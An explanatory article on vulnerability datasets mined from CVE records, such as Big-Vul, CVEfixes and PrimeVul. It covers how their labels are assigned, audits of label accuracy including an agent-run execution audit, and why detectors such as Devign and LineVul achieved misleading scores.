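# Big-Vul, CVEfixes and other vulnerability datasets mined from CVE records

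## How a vulnerability record becomes a labelled function

Big-Vul and CVEfixes are two large collections of code from open-source projects that researchers use to train and test programs that detect security vulnerabilities. Big-Vul (2020) covers C and C++, and CVEfixes (2021) covers 27 languages. In both, a script picked the examples by following links from public vulnerability records to the code changes that repaired the vulnerabilities. Users of the data treat the earlier version of any code that a repair changed as vulnerable. Several later datasets use the same procedure, so its strengths and faults affect much of the research on learned vulnerability detection.

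### Records, weakness types and fixes

The datasets are built from CVE records. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each disclosed software vulnerability its own identifier. For instance, CVE-2021-44228 is the flaw in the logging tool Log4j that exposed millions of applications to attack. More than 40,000 new records appeared in 2024, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025).

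The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists every CVE record. Its staff, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), add details such as a severity score from 0 to 10, a list of affected products and a weakness type. The weakness types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a separate catalogue of kinds of defects. For example, CWE-125 is an out-of-bounds read, where a program reads memory outside a buffer. It belongs to the broader CWE-119, which covers any operation outside a buffer's limits.

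Open-source projects keep their history in version-control systems, mostly Git, as a series of commits. Each commit records a change to one or more files and is identified by a code called a hash. When a project repairs a vulnerability, the NVD entry may gain a link to the fixing commit, but most entries have no usable link. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, downloaded all 404,454 records in the NVD to build a new dataset, VulSpot, and found 30,773 with a patch link to a commit on GitHub or on the Linux kernel's own server, or about one in thirteen. Mined data therefore covers vulnerabilities that somebody found, reported, fixed in public and linked, and these may not resemble the ones still undiscovered in code.

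### Why researchers turned away from synthetic programs

Earlier work on learned detection often used artificial programs, commonly those in the Juliet Test Suite. Juliet is a benchmark for static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. Each program contains a known weakness and is paired with a version without it. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, counted 253,002 functions in Juliet and found no wrong labels in a sample of 70, as expected when each defect is planted deliberately.

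Juliet's programs are repetitive because a generator produces them from fixed rules, with small changes to the control flow, internal calls or literal values. Croft and colleagues found that only 16.3% of Juliet's functions had no near-copy with the same label. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) add in *DiverseVul* that the test cases stand alone, each built around a known pattern, and miss much of the complexity of vulnerabilities in real projects. In a real project, the missing check may belong in one function while the buffer's size is set in another file.

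Static analysis tools can label millions of functions in real code, but their many false alarms become false labels. Expert labelling is slow. Three security researchers spent about 600 hours sorting the commits behind Devign, a dataset whose public release covers two projects. CVE records seemed to avoid both problems, because developers and analysts had already judged that a vulnerability existed and that a particular commit fixed it, and a script could easily collect those judgements.

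### The labelling rule

A commit shows which text changed. It does not mark any function as vulnerable. To get from one to the other, Big-Vul and its successors use a rule that Ni, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *MegaVul*, spell out:

- Each function that the fixing commit changed counts as "vulnerable" in its version from just before the commit.
- The same function counts as "not vulnerable" in its version from after the commit.
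- Every function that the commit left alone, in the files it touched, also counts as "not vulnerable".

Take an invented file, `packet.c`, with 20 functions. A CVE record describes an out-of-bounds read in it, and the fixing commit changes three functions. In `read_header` the developer adds the missing length check. In `parse_packet`, which calls `read_header`, the developer passes the length along as a new argument. In `print_stats` the developer corrects a spelling mistake, having noticed it on the way past. The rule yields 23 examples:

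| Functions in `packet.c` | Version | Label | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 changed by the commit | before the fix | vulnerable | 3 |
| the same 3 | after the fix | not vulnerable | 3 |
| 17 untouched | unchanged | not vulnerable | 17 |

So 13% of the examples are labelled "vulnerable". Only `read_header` contained the defect, so two of the three "vulnerable" labels are wrong. The 17 untouched functions count as safe because the commit did not change them, but nobody has examined them.

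In real collections, untouched functions far outnumber all others. They make up 93% of the "not vulnerable" C and C++ functions in VulSpot, while fixed versions make up only 6%. The "not vulnerable" examples given to a detector therefore vary widely in how closely they resemble vulnerable functions. Ouchebara and Dupont found that a fixed function differs from its vulnerable version by a median of two statements, whereas an untouched function may share only a file with the vulnerable one.

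Some datasets, including Big-Vul, apply the rule to individual lines and mark as vulnerable those that the commit deleted or modified. This fails when a fix only adds code. The length check in `read_header` is new, so the earlier version has no line to mark. Such fixes account for 32.6% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions in VulSpot and a higher share of memory leaks, where the usual repair is to insert a missing instruction that frees the memory. For these fixes, Ouchebara and Dupont link the inserted code to an existing statement that it protects, such as the copy operation that used an unchecked pointer.

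### Big-Vul

Fan, Li and colleagues built Big-Vul from CVE records and the GitHub projects those records link to (*A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, 2020). For each record they collected the identifier, severity score and summary, then downloaded the project's repository and extracted the code changes. The dataset, in CSV format, covers 3,754 vulnerabilities of 91 types from 348 projects. Collection stopped in March 2019.

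Those figures count vulnerabilities, while counts of functions vary from paper to paper because more than one version of the dataset circulates. The common cleaned release, which Croft and colleagues examined, has 188,636 functions, of which 10,900 (5.78%) are labelled vulnerable. Chen and colleagues list a larger version with 264,919 functions, of which 11,823 (4.5%) are vulnerable. *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* (2024) has a smaller selection of 5,554 vulnerable functions and 151,801 others.

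The versions are easy to mix up. *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation* (2025) lists 11,823 vulnerable and 253,096 other functions, which add up to the size of the larger version, but gives the total as 188,636, which is the size of the cleaned one. Papers also differ on what the number 3,754 counts. Fan and colleagues use it for vulnerabilities and Chen and colleagues for commits, while Ni and colleagues count 3,539 CVE identifiers and 4,058 commits. Two detectors with scores "on Big-Vul" may therefore not have used the same data.

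Croft and colleagues found that one project, the Chromium browser, supplies 36% of the dataset's vulnerable entries. Fan and colleagues separated functions with a simple tool called Lizard, and Ni and colleagues report that the dataset contains incomplete functions and entries that join several functions into one.

### CVEfixes

Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen (2021) released the *CVEfixes* collection tool along with the data, so anyone could rerun the process as new records came in. The tool works in six steps.

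1. The tool downloads the NVD's data feeds, which reach back to 2002, and discards every record without a link to a fix.
2. It reads the CWE types from the remaining records and fetches their definitions. Some records have too little information for a type, and the tool keeps them under a separate code.
3. It selects the fixes on three code-hosting sites, GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. These held more than 80% of all linked fixes, and GitHub held 98% of that share. Fixes on other servers drop out, as do repositories that have since disappeared.
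4. It makes a temporary copy of each repository and uses the commit's hash to retrieve the code from before and after the fix.
5. From each changed file it saves both full versions and the difference between them, and a classifier guesses the programming language. From each changed method (roughly, a function) it saves the code, the name, the length, a measure of complexity and a flag that tells the version before the fix from the version after it.
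6. It writes everything to a relational database, a set of linked tables for CVE records, CWE types, repositories, commits, files and methods. Separate linking tables handle the untidy cases, where one commit repairs several vulnerabilities or one vulnerability takes several commits.

The first release took in all CVE records up to 9 June 2021. Moonen and Vidziunas (2022), in *CVEfixes Dataset v1.0.7*, and the later *CVEfixes Dataset* (2024) give the figures for its growth:

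| Records up to | CVE records | Fixing commits | Projects | Functions or methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2021 | 5,365 | 5,495 | 1,754 | 50,322 |
| August 2022 | 7,637 | 7,798 | 2,487 | 98,250 |
| July 2024 | 11,873 | 12,107 | 4,249 | 138,974 |

The flag in step 5 means "before the fix", not "vulnerable". Users infer that a method is vulnerable when they apply the labelling rule. For example, to collect vulnerable C code, they would query the database for all methods in C files flagged "before". To include functions that the fix didn't change, they must extract them from the stored files. Chen and colleagues worked with a C and C++ portion of 168,089 functions, 8,932 of them "vulnerable", which is very different from the table of changed methods that Bhandari and colleagues describe.

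In the first release, 14,235 of the table's 50,322 methods (28%) come from one project, GeniXCMS, a little-known website management system written in PHP. The Linux kernel has far more vulnerabilities than any other project (973) but supplies only 4,303 methods. GeniXCMS is not among the ten projects with the most fixing commits, and the tenth has 43, so the GeniXCMS commits must have changed more than 330 methods each on average. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the way such projects divide up their code may force a security fix to spread widely. Perhaps, but it is hard to picture a repair that needs 330 methods, and commits that bundle a fix with many other changes would produce the same pattern. Studies that use only the C and C++ code avoid GeniXCMS, but it will make up a large share of the data for anyone who trains on all 27 languages, unless they cap the number of methods taken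 from it.

### Later datasets and a changing source

Three later datasets recur in the research. Chen and colleagues built DiverseVul (2023) from two websites that track security issues, collecting 18,945 vulnerable functions from 797 projects. Ni and colleagues returned to the CVE records for MegaVul (2024), followed links to 28 code-hosting sites and used a proper parser to separate functions, which gave them 17,380 vulnerable ones. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents PrimeVul, which merges Big-Vul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and a similar set called CrossVul, removes duplicates and applies stricter labelling rules, leaving 6,968 vulnerable functions. PrimeVul is still used as a benchmark, for example in *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (September 2026), which compares detection systems on it.

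All of these datasets depend, directly or indirectly, on what people choose to report and link, and those habits have changed. In February 2024 the Linux kernel became a CVE Numbering Authority, which can assign CVE identifiers itself. The aim was to handle the kernel's vulnerabilities more accurately, according to *Linux Kernel Achieves CVE Numbering Authority Status* (2024), a post from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. In its documentation, the kernel team told readers to expect a "seemingly large number of CVEs". Coopersmith (2024), in *CVEs issued by the Linux kernel CNA*, relayed that by 1 May 2024 the team had assigned 304 identifiers in the 2021 series alone, years after the fact.

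The effect on mined datasets is large. Linux accounts for about 20% of the CVE records in MegaVul, which ends in October 2023. In VulSpot, which runs to October 2026, the kernel supplies 75.1% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions. Its share is even higher among the newest records, which a careful researcher would want to use for testing. When Ouchebara and Dupont set these aside as a test set, only 337 of its 1,548 vulnerable functions came from outside the kernel. They also offer a version that caps the kernel's recent contribution at its earlier yearly average, which reduces its share to 29.7%. Without a correction like this, a score on recent C and C++ data mostly measures performance on the kernel.

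NIST (2026) announced in April that NVD staff would no longer try to analyse every CVE record. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although the staff processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, a backlog that began in early 2024 kept growing. They now give priority to the records that pose the widest risk and have set no date for analysing the rest, including backlogged records from before March 2026. Every record still appears in the database, but mining scripts depend on the details that NVD staff add. CVEfixes takes its weakness types from the NVD, and the VulSpot pipeline follows only links tagged "Patch", so scripts like these may extract less from the lower-priority records.

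## How often the labels are wrong, and why

All three changed functions in the invented `packet.c` received the same label, though they played very different parts in the vulnerability. A "vulnerable" label could mean any of four things:

- The fixing commit changed the function.
- The change was relevant to the fix.
- The function contained the defect.
- Some input triggers the defect when the program runs.

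A mining script can show only that a commit changed a function. The commit changed `print_stats`, but that change had nothing to do with the fix. The change to `parse_packet` was relevant to the fix, but the defect was in `read_header`. Whether anyone could trigger the defect depends on code outside the file, since an earlier check might already reject every packet with a false length. Anyone training a detector wants functions that contain the defect, but auditors have held the labels to different standards. This explains much of the disagreement between their figures, which range from 24% to 80% for Devign alone.

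### Audits by hand

Croft and colleagues drew 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset. Two of the researchers independently read the fixing commit, the vulnerability's description and the whole function, then judged whether the changed lines were functionally relevant to the reported vulnerability. In ambiguous cases, such as a function that calls a vulnerable one, they kept the label. By this fairly lenient standard, the labels were correct for 54% of the functions from Big-Vul, 80% from Devign and 29% from D2A, a dataset labelled with a static analysis tool.

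In Big-Vul, 47% of the wrong labels came from commits that did not fix the vulnerability in question. Most of these errors involved Chromium, whose main repository is not on GitHub and whose vulnerability reports mostly linked to the wrong changes. Another 28% of the wrong labels were on functions that developers had changed to accommodate a fix elsewhere. The remaining 25% were on functions changed for unrelated reasons, such as style cleanup or other work included in the same commit as the fix.

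Chen and colleagues were stricter. They accepted a label only if the vulnerability was in that function and not spread across several, and they did not count functions that call a vulnerable one. In a sample of 50 functions from Big-Vul, CVEfixes and CrossVul, 36% of the labels passed, including 25% of those from Big-Vul and 52% of those from CVEfixes. Ding and colleagues, and later Ouchebara and Dupont, repeat the percentages for these two datasets, which makes the percentages look better established than they are. They fit samples of 32 Big-Vul and 29 CVEfixes functions (some functions are in more than one dataset), so the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 13–42% and 34–69%. The CVEfixes figure also covers only C and C++, which leaves out the thousands of PHP methods from GeniXCMS.

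Ding and colleagues applied the same strict rule to 50 functions from Devign, with three annotators and a majority vote. Only 24% of the labels were right, although experts had spent 600 hours sorting Devign's commits. Many of the commits did not fix a security vulnerability, and when one did, every function it changed was labelled vulnerable.

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) reports the largest manual audit. Two researchers spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions, judging whether each was the source of the vulnerability. If developers could have put the missing check in either a function or its caller, only the called function counted. The researchers examined 100 functions from each dataset and found 39 vulnerable in Big-Vul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul.

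Two teams judged the same code, which shows how much the standard matters. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that all 70 Big-Vul functions examined by Croft and colleagues are among the 100 examined by Risse and colleagues. The teams agreed on 54 of the 70. The published agreement rates imply that Croft and colleagues accepted 38 labels and Risse and colleagues only 26, and that Croft and colleagues were the ones who accepted the label in 14 of the 16 disagreements. Risse and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the treatment of callers, which is plausible. They also suggest that Croft and colleagues included functions labelled "not vulnerable" in their average, but Croft and colleagues judged only functions labelled vulnerable.

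The causes of error in Big-Vul point the same way. The counts for the two smaller audits follow from their percentages:

| Why the label was wrong | Croft and colleagues (70 functions) | Chen and colleagues (32) | Risse and colleagues (100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commit did not fix the vulnerability | 15 | counted as unrelated | 13 |
| Change only supported a fix elsewhere | 9 | 3 | 29 |
| Change was unrelated to the fix | 8 | 16 | 19 |
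| Defect was spread over several functions | counted as correct | 5 | not a category |
| All wrong labels | 32 | 24 | 61 |

Supporting changes, where a function was relevant to the fix but did not contain the defect, make up 13% of the functions Croft and colleagues examined and 29% of those Risse and colleagues examined.

Risse and colleagues needed information from outside the function to judge each of the 151 functions they accepted as vulnerable. One function in their DiverseVul sample divides by an argument, `num_splits`, and the program crashes if that argument is zero. A reader can't tell from the function alone whether any caller passes a zero.

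### An audit that ran the code

Zhang and Chen set out to settle such questions by experiment. They had an agent, Claude Opus 5.0 running in the coding tool Claude Code, work through every function labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul and try to produce executable evidence of a defect. For each function the agent followed the same procedure:

1. It rebuilt the project as it stood just before the fixing commit. If it could not run the whole project, it compiled the real function with the types, checks and callees that mattered.
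2. It read the fix and the surrounding code, then wrote down the suspected cause, a route to the function and a tool able to detect the failure. For memory errors this was usually a sanitizer, which adds checks to a program and reports any invalid access as it happens.
3. It wrote an input, ran it, and revised it in light of the result.
4. It ran the same input on the fixed version and checked whether the failure came from the labelled function or from somewhere else, such as a caller or the agent's own test program.
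5. It saved the code, inputs and logs so that other people could replay the experiment.

A function counted as "confirmed" if the agent triggered a real defect and traced it to that function. A failed attack was not enough to overturn a label. For a "correction", the agent had to meet seven conditions, among them that the disputed line had run and that the tool could have detected the suspected defect. It also had to give a reason, grounded in the source code, why the function was not at fault. Everything else stayed unresolved. After a review of some of the decisions, the results were:

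| Outcome | Big-Vul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed | 4,412 (40.5%) | 5,537 (92.2%) | 10,561 (55.7%) |
| Label corrected | 4,730 (43.4%) | 87 (1.4%) | 2,002 (10.6%) |
| Attacked but undecided | 1,480 (13.6%) | 374 (6.2%) | 6,127 (32.3%) |
| No usable run | 278 (2.6%) | 6 (0.1%) | 255 (1.3%) |
| Total | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 |

Even if every unresolved Big-Vul function contained a defect, only 57% of the labels would be right.

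A vulnerability in zstd, Facebook's compression library, accounts for three of the corrections. The record for CVE-2019-11922 describes a race condition that could let an attacker write outside the output buffer if it was smaller than the recommended size. The fixing commit changed four functions, and Big-Vul labels all four vulnerable. The developers had added a check on the space left in the buffer to one of them, `ZSTD_buildCTable`, but only debugging messages to the other three.

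The agent inferred from this change that the old function could write one byte to a buffer that was already full. It took three rounds to trigger that write. In the first, the agent's own test program made the bad write, so the result was not evidence of a bug in zstd. In the second, the agent tried 19 compression levels and 40 input shapes, looking for a buffer size at which one of the compressor's tables would end exactly on the last byte. In the third, it built a 40-record input that made the compressor take the faulty branch just as the space ran out. The old version wrote one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, while the fixed version, given the same input, returned an error because the buffer was too small.

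The agent therefore confirmed the label on `ZSTD_buildCTable` and corrected the other three, since the changed lines in those functions had run in both versions without a fault. One of the three calls the faulty function, so it might have kept its label under Croft and colleagues' treatment of callers. The experiment also cast doubt on the official weakness type, CWE-362 (a race condition), because the fault the agent found was a missing size check.

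To check the agent's decisions, Zhang and Chen compared them with the earlier audits, leaving out functions on which either side had reached no decision. The agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of 92 Big-Vul functions (77%, Cohen's kappa 0.55) and 68 of 87 DiverseVul functions (kappa 0.50), and with Croft and colleagues on 43 of 63 Big-Vul functions (kappa 0.36). Kappa adjusts for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect. The two human teams also agreed with each other 77% of the time.

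In 17 of the 21 Big-Vul disagreements with Risse and colleagues, the agent confirmed a function that they had judged secure. In seven of these cases, they had placed the recorded vulnerability in another function of the same commit. In the other ten, they had concluded that the commit was not a security fix. Both sides can be right, because "confirmed" means only that the function contains a real defect. That defect need not be the one in the CVE record, the fix may not remove it, and an attacker may not be able to reach it. The 17 functions are more than a third of the agent's 48 confirmations in this sample. If the sample is typical and Risse and colleagues judged these cases correctly, about 1,500 of the 4,412 confirmed functions in Big-Vul contain some defect other than the one that put them in the dataset.

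Zhang and Chen also reviewed 581 randomly chosen decisions without knowing what the agent had decided. They supported 92 of 100 confirmations and 99 of 100 corrections from Big-Vul, and at least 90% in every group. In one mistaken PrimeVul decision, the program had failed in a caller before the labelled function received the input. The reviewers had helped write the criteria, and they worked from evidence the agent had gathered. Their review is a good check on whether the decisions follow from that evidence, but a weaker one on whether the agent missed something. The agent attempted each audit only once, so nobody knows how often a second attempt would end differently.

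### Wrong "safe" labels and missing code

All of these accuracy figures are for functions labelled vulnerable. Nobody can prove that a function has no vulnerabilities, so there is no comparable figure for the "not vulnerable" labels, which are far more numerous.

Some labelling errors show up as contradictions. Croft and colleagues found identical functions in Big-Vul with opposite labels. Typically, developers had left a function unchanged while fixing something else in the same file, so the labelling rule marked it safe, and someone later reported a vulnerability in it. Such cases were few, but they include only vulnerabilities that were eventually found. In a dataset from an earlier study, Croft and two colleagues had counted at least twice as many of these latent vulnerabilities as known ones. Zhang and Chen pooled Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul and found that 2,707 of the 25,807 distinct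 functions labelled vulnerable (10.5%) were also labelled "not vulnerable" elsewhere in the pool. At least one label in each pair must be wrong, but it could be either.

Risse and colleagues examined 90 functions labelled safe and, for 82 of them, could imagine a reasonable program in which the function would cause a vulnerability. This means that a "safe" label, like a "vulnerable" one, usually depends on the surrounding program. It isn't evidence that the functions are vulnerable in the programs they came from.

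Sometimes the label is right but the code is incomplete. Croft and colleagues detected missing text in 33,246 Big-Vul entries, or 18%. Nearly all were missing only something at the start, usually a return type written on the line above the function's name, and the gaps made no significant difference when they trained a detector. Occasionally, though, the missing text includes the vulnerable code. Zhang and Chen describe a Big-Vul entry that contains only 23 of a function's original 129 lines. The invalid memory access was in the omitted lines, and the fragment ran without fault.

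Line-level labels can also be missing or wrong. Among the 5,194 vulnerable C and C++ functions in VulSpot whose fixes only added code, Ouchebara and Dupont found that the usual method marks no line in 4,248 and the wrong lines in the other 946, often because the new code had changed the indentation of an old line. By linking the added code to an existing statement, they find a location for 99.3% of the functions that had none. For 28% of these, though, the best link is just a shared name, and they have not yet checked the linking rules by hand.

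### Remedies and their costs

Careful labelling by hand works, but it is slow. Ding and colleagues found that 94% of the labels were right in SVEN, a hand-labelled dataset with only 803 vulnerable functions. For PrimeVul they replaced the human judgement with two rules, and kept a function if it met either:

- It was the only function that a security-related commit changed. In a manual check, 86% of these labels were right.
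- The NVD description named the function, or named its file and the commit changed no other function in that file. Here 92% were right.

For `packet.c`, these rules would keep `read_header` if the description named it and would otherwise drop the whole commit. Losses like this explain why PrimeVul has far fewer vulnerable functions than DiverseVul, even though DiverseVul is only one of its four sources. The functions that remain come disproportionately from small or well-documented fixes. But the rules do produce accurate labels. When Zhang and Chen's agent tested PrimeVul by execution, it overturned only 1.4% of the labels.

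Both rules need a commit already known to fix a vulnerability, and the second also needs an NVD entry. In *CleanVul*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted to use fixes that have no NVD entry, so they searched the commit messages of 127,063 GitHub repositories for security keywords and collected 43,029 changed functions. The keywords also matched unrelated commits, such as one whose message contained the word "attack" because it was about the rules for attacking peaceful towns in a computer game. In a sample of 487 changes, only 28.7% fixed a vulnerability. Of 136 unrelated changes that they sorted by type, 41% were to tests and 38% were ordinary bug fixes or new features.

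To clean this up, Li and colleagues filtered out tests by name and had a language model score each remaining change from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning clearly a vulnerability fix. The model read the code before and after the change, the commit message and the other functions in the commit. Keeping scores of 3 and above raised the accuracy to 90.6%, and keeping only 4s raised it to 97.3%. On these figures, the stricter setting discards about half of the genuine fixes. These accuracies also compare less favorably with PrimeVul's 86% than they appear to, because Li and colleagues checked whether the change helped to fix a vulnerability, not whether the function had contained it, so the adjustment to `parse_packet` could pass.

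Ouchebara and Dupont leave more of the choice to the user. Each vulnerable function in VulSpot has a confidence tier:

- High, if the commit changed only that function or the CVE description names it.
- Medium, if the commit changed several files but no other function in that file.
- Low, if the commit changed several functions in the file and its message names this one.

Other functions in a tangled commit are not labeled "vulnerable". Of the C and C++ functions, 81% are in the high tier. The high tier's rules are close to PrimeVul's, so its labels are probably about as accurate, but the tiers have not yet been manually audited.

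| Remedy | Vulnerable functions kept | Accuracy in a check | What counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling by hand (SVEN) | 803 | 94% | contains the defect |
| Two filtering rules (PrimeVul) | 6,968 | 86% and 92% | contains the defect |
| Model's score of 3 or 4 (CleanVul) | 8,198 | 90.6% | change fixes a vulnerability |
| Model's score of 4 (CleanVul) | 6,368 | 97.3% | change fixes a vulnerability |
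| Confidence tiers (VulSpot, C and C++) | 15,932 | no audit yet | |
| Execution (VulValidate) | 15,890 | 90–92% | an input triggers a real defect |

Execution produces the best evidence, since anyone who doubts a label can repeat the experiment. Detectors also score worse against the corrected labels. The audit of all 35,849 functions cost about $60,000, and each function took less than $2 and about 20 minutes of the agent's time. That is cheap compared with expert labour but costs far more than a filtering rule. Zhang and Chen also had to exclude the 24% of functions that the agent could not resolve. The corrected data therefore favours defects that an agent can trigger, and it probably omits some vulnerabilities that need unusual hardware, rare timing or a project that is hard to build.

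## How detectors trained on this data work, and why their scores misled

Most detectors trained on these datasets take the code of a single function and return a number between 0 and 1. Anything above a cut-off, often 0.5, counts as an alarm. Training adjusts the detector's weights so that its outputs match the labels, including the wrong ones, as closely as possible. Researchers then test the detector on functions they kept out of training and usually report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, recall is the share of vulnerable functions found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

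### Devign: code as a graph

Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) published *Devign* a year before Big-Vul came out, so they had to build their own dataset. They collected commits with security keywords in their messages from four C projects: the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg. They sorted the commits by hand, then labelled functions changed by a vulnerability fix "vulnerable" and functions changed by the other commits "not vulnerable". This produced 58,965 usable functions, 47% of them labelled vulnerable.

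Devign turns each function into a graph. The nodes are pieces of code, from whole statements down to single variables, and four kinds of edges connect them:

- Syntax edges link a piece of code to its parts, such as a function call to its arguments.
- Control-flow edges link a statement to those that can run next.
- Data-flow edges link places that use the same variable, such as the line that sets a length and the copy operation that relies on it.
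- Token-order edges link neighbouring words in the source text.

Each node starts with a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its text and its type. The network then updates all the vectors in rounds of "message passing". Write hᵢ for the current vector of node i. In one round, node j adds up what arrives along each type of edge p:

aⱼₚ = Σᵢ (Wₚhᵢ + b)

The sum runs over every node i with an edge of type p leading to j. Wₚ is a matrix of learned weights, one for each edge type, and b is a learned constant. The node's new vector is then

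hⱼ′ = GRU(hⱼ, Σₚ aⱼₚ)

where GRU, a gated recurrent unit, is a learned formula for mixing the old vector with the incoming information. In the invented `read_header`, one round could carry information about where the length was set to the operation that uses it. Devign runs six rounds, so information can travel along six edges. In principle that is enough for the vector of a nearby read to depend on whether a length check comes before it.

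The readout converts all the node vectors into one score, using two branches. One takes the final vectors, and the other takes the final vectors joined to the original ones. In each branch, small filters slide along the list of nodes, and a small network processes the strongest responses. Devign multiplies the two branches' outputs element by element, averages the products and maps the average to a value between 0 and 1. F1 on the four projects combined was 73.26% with this readout and 69.37% with a simpler one that adds up the nodes.

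An F1 of 73% is only about nine points higher than the score from calling every function in this data vulnerable, which is about 64%. When Zhou and colleagues used test sets in which only 10% of the functions were vulnerable, F1 fell to 27.25%, compared with 10.41% for the best static analysis tool they tried. They also reported 74.11% accuracy on 112 functions from recent CVE records, but all 112 were labelled vulnerable, so that test couldn't measure false alarms.

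Devign did poorly when other researchers later retrained it on Big-Vul. Its F1 was 0.26 in the paper that introduced LineVul and 0.27 in Zhang and Chen's experiments.

### LineVul: code as text

*LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) uses a language model instead of the graph. The model, CodeBERT, had already been trained on a large collection of public code, and Fu and Tantithamthavorn fine-tuned it (continued its training) on Big-Vul's functions and labels. LineVul splits a function into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and accepts at most 512, so it can miss a defect near the end of a longer function.

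The tokens pass through twelve layers that use "attention". Each layer calculates a weight for every pair of tokens, then uses those weights to mix the tokens' vectors into a new vector for each token. The standard formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The layer compares the vectors in Q with those in K, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1 for each token, and the layer uses them to mix the vectors in V. A final step converts the result into a score for the whole function.

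LineVul reuses the attention weights to suggest where the defect is. It adds up each token's attention scores across the layers, totals them for each line and ranks the lines. The method needs no line labels in training, though summing probably favours long lines. In 65% of the vulnerable functions that LineVul correctly flagged, at least one line labelled vulnerable ranked in the top ten. About one in six of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions has fewer than ten lines, so a top-ten ranking is not very informative for those functions.

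LineVul became known for its function-level scores. On Big-Vul it reached a precision of 0.97, recall of 0.86 and F1 of 0.91, while the best of seven earlier methods had an F1 of 0.35. Fu and Tantithamthavorn credited CodeBERT's prior training and its ability to connect distant parts of a function. But in their own ablation, which removed one component at a time, F1 was still 0.80 without the prior training. It dropped to 0.42 when they kept whole words as tokens instead of splitting rare names into fragments. Much of the score may therefore have come from the names in the code, which can identify a project or component without revealing whether a check is missing.

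### What a score means when vulnerabilities are rare

In Big-Vul's common release, 5.78% of functions are labelled vulnerable. Nobody knows the share in ordinary code, but it is surely much lower. Suppose a detector finds 80% of vulnerable functions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Here is what happens when someone runs it on 100,000 functions:

| Share vulnerable | Vulnerable functions | Found | False alarms | Precision |
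| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.78%, as in Big-Vul | 5,780 | 4,624 | 942 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 999 | 7% |

With recall r, false-alarm rate f and vulnerable share s, precision is rs / (rs + f(1 − s)). The detector is the same in both rows, but five in six of its alarms are correct on the first set of functions and only about one in 13 on the second. LineVul's published figures imply a false-alarm rate of only about 0.16%, but its precision would still fall from 97% to roughly 35% if 1 function in 1,000 were vulnerable.

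Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is an even worse guide, because a program that never reports a vulnerability is 94% accurate on Big-Vul.

### Copies, near-copies and easy contrasts

Developers copy code, and mined datasets often contain several versions of the same file. If a test function has a copy in the training data, a detector can get it right from memory. This is a form of data leakage, and the amount depends on the definition:

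| Measured by | What counts as a copy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ding and colleagues | a vulnerable test function that, apart from spacing, is identical to a training function with either label | 12.7% of vulnerable test functions in Big-Vul, 18.9% in CVEfixes |
| Ouchebara and Dupont | a vulnerable test function that shares at least 80% of its five-token sequences with a training function with either label | 57% of vulnerable test functions in VulSpot, under a random split |
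| Croft and colleagues | any function similar to another with the same label, even if some statements differ | 17% of all functions in Big-Vul |

Such copies had almost no effect on LineVul's high score on Big-Vul. When Croft and colleagues removed the same-label clones that the training and test sets shared, its recall went from 76.5% to 76.2% and its precision from 92.0% to 92.2%. Scores did fall on Devign's data and on the synthetic programs in Juliet, and they collapsed on D2A.

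The definitions explain most of the apparent conflict. Exact copies are too few to matter much. Even if LineVul had caught all of them, removing 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions would have cut its recall only to about 73%. Some copies, and most near-copies in VulSpot, have the opposite label, which makes the test harder. Half of VulSpot's vulnerable test functions had their own fixed version in the training data, labelled "not vulnerable", so a detector that relied on the resemblance would get them wrong. Croft and colleagues deliberately did not count such pairs as clones, since a detector should be able to tell them apart.

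*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) pooled seven datasets and cut 304,726 pairs of "before" and "after" functions to 100,745. Most of the removed pairs, 180,241, had identical "before" and "after" code, and 177,842 of those came from Big-Vul. Big-Vul labels almost the same number of functions (177,736) "not vulnerable", so these are evidently the functions that the fixing commits left unchanged. They are useless as examples of a repair, but they aren't leaked test data. The paper also removed 973 pairs whose vulnerable version matched the fixed version in another pair, and 22,767 repeated pairs, nearly all from CVEfixes. The repeated pairs in CVEfixes make up 54% of its total and are a real leakage risk under a random split.

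By the same count, nearly every "not vulnerable" example in this release of Big-Vul is an untouched function, and almost none are fixed versions. This may better explain LineVul's score, because a detector can do well by learning which kinds of function tend to change in security commits. In Devign's data, functions with either label had been changed by some commit, and LineVul did much worse there. Croft and colleagues measured its Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guesswork) at 0.83 on Big-Vul and 0.28 on Devign. Devign's public data is also much smaller, which may account for part of the gap.

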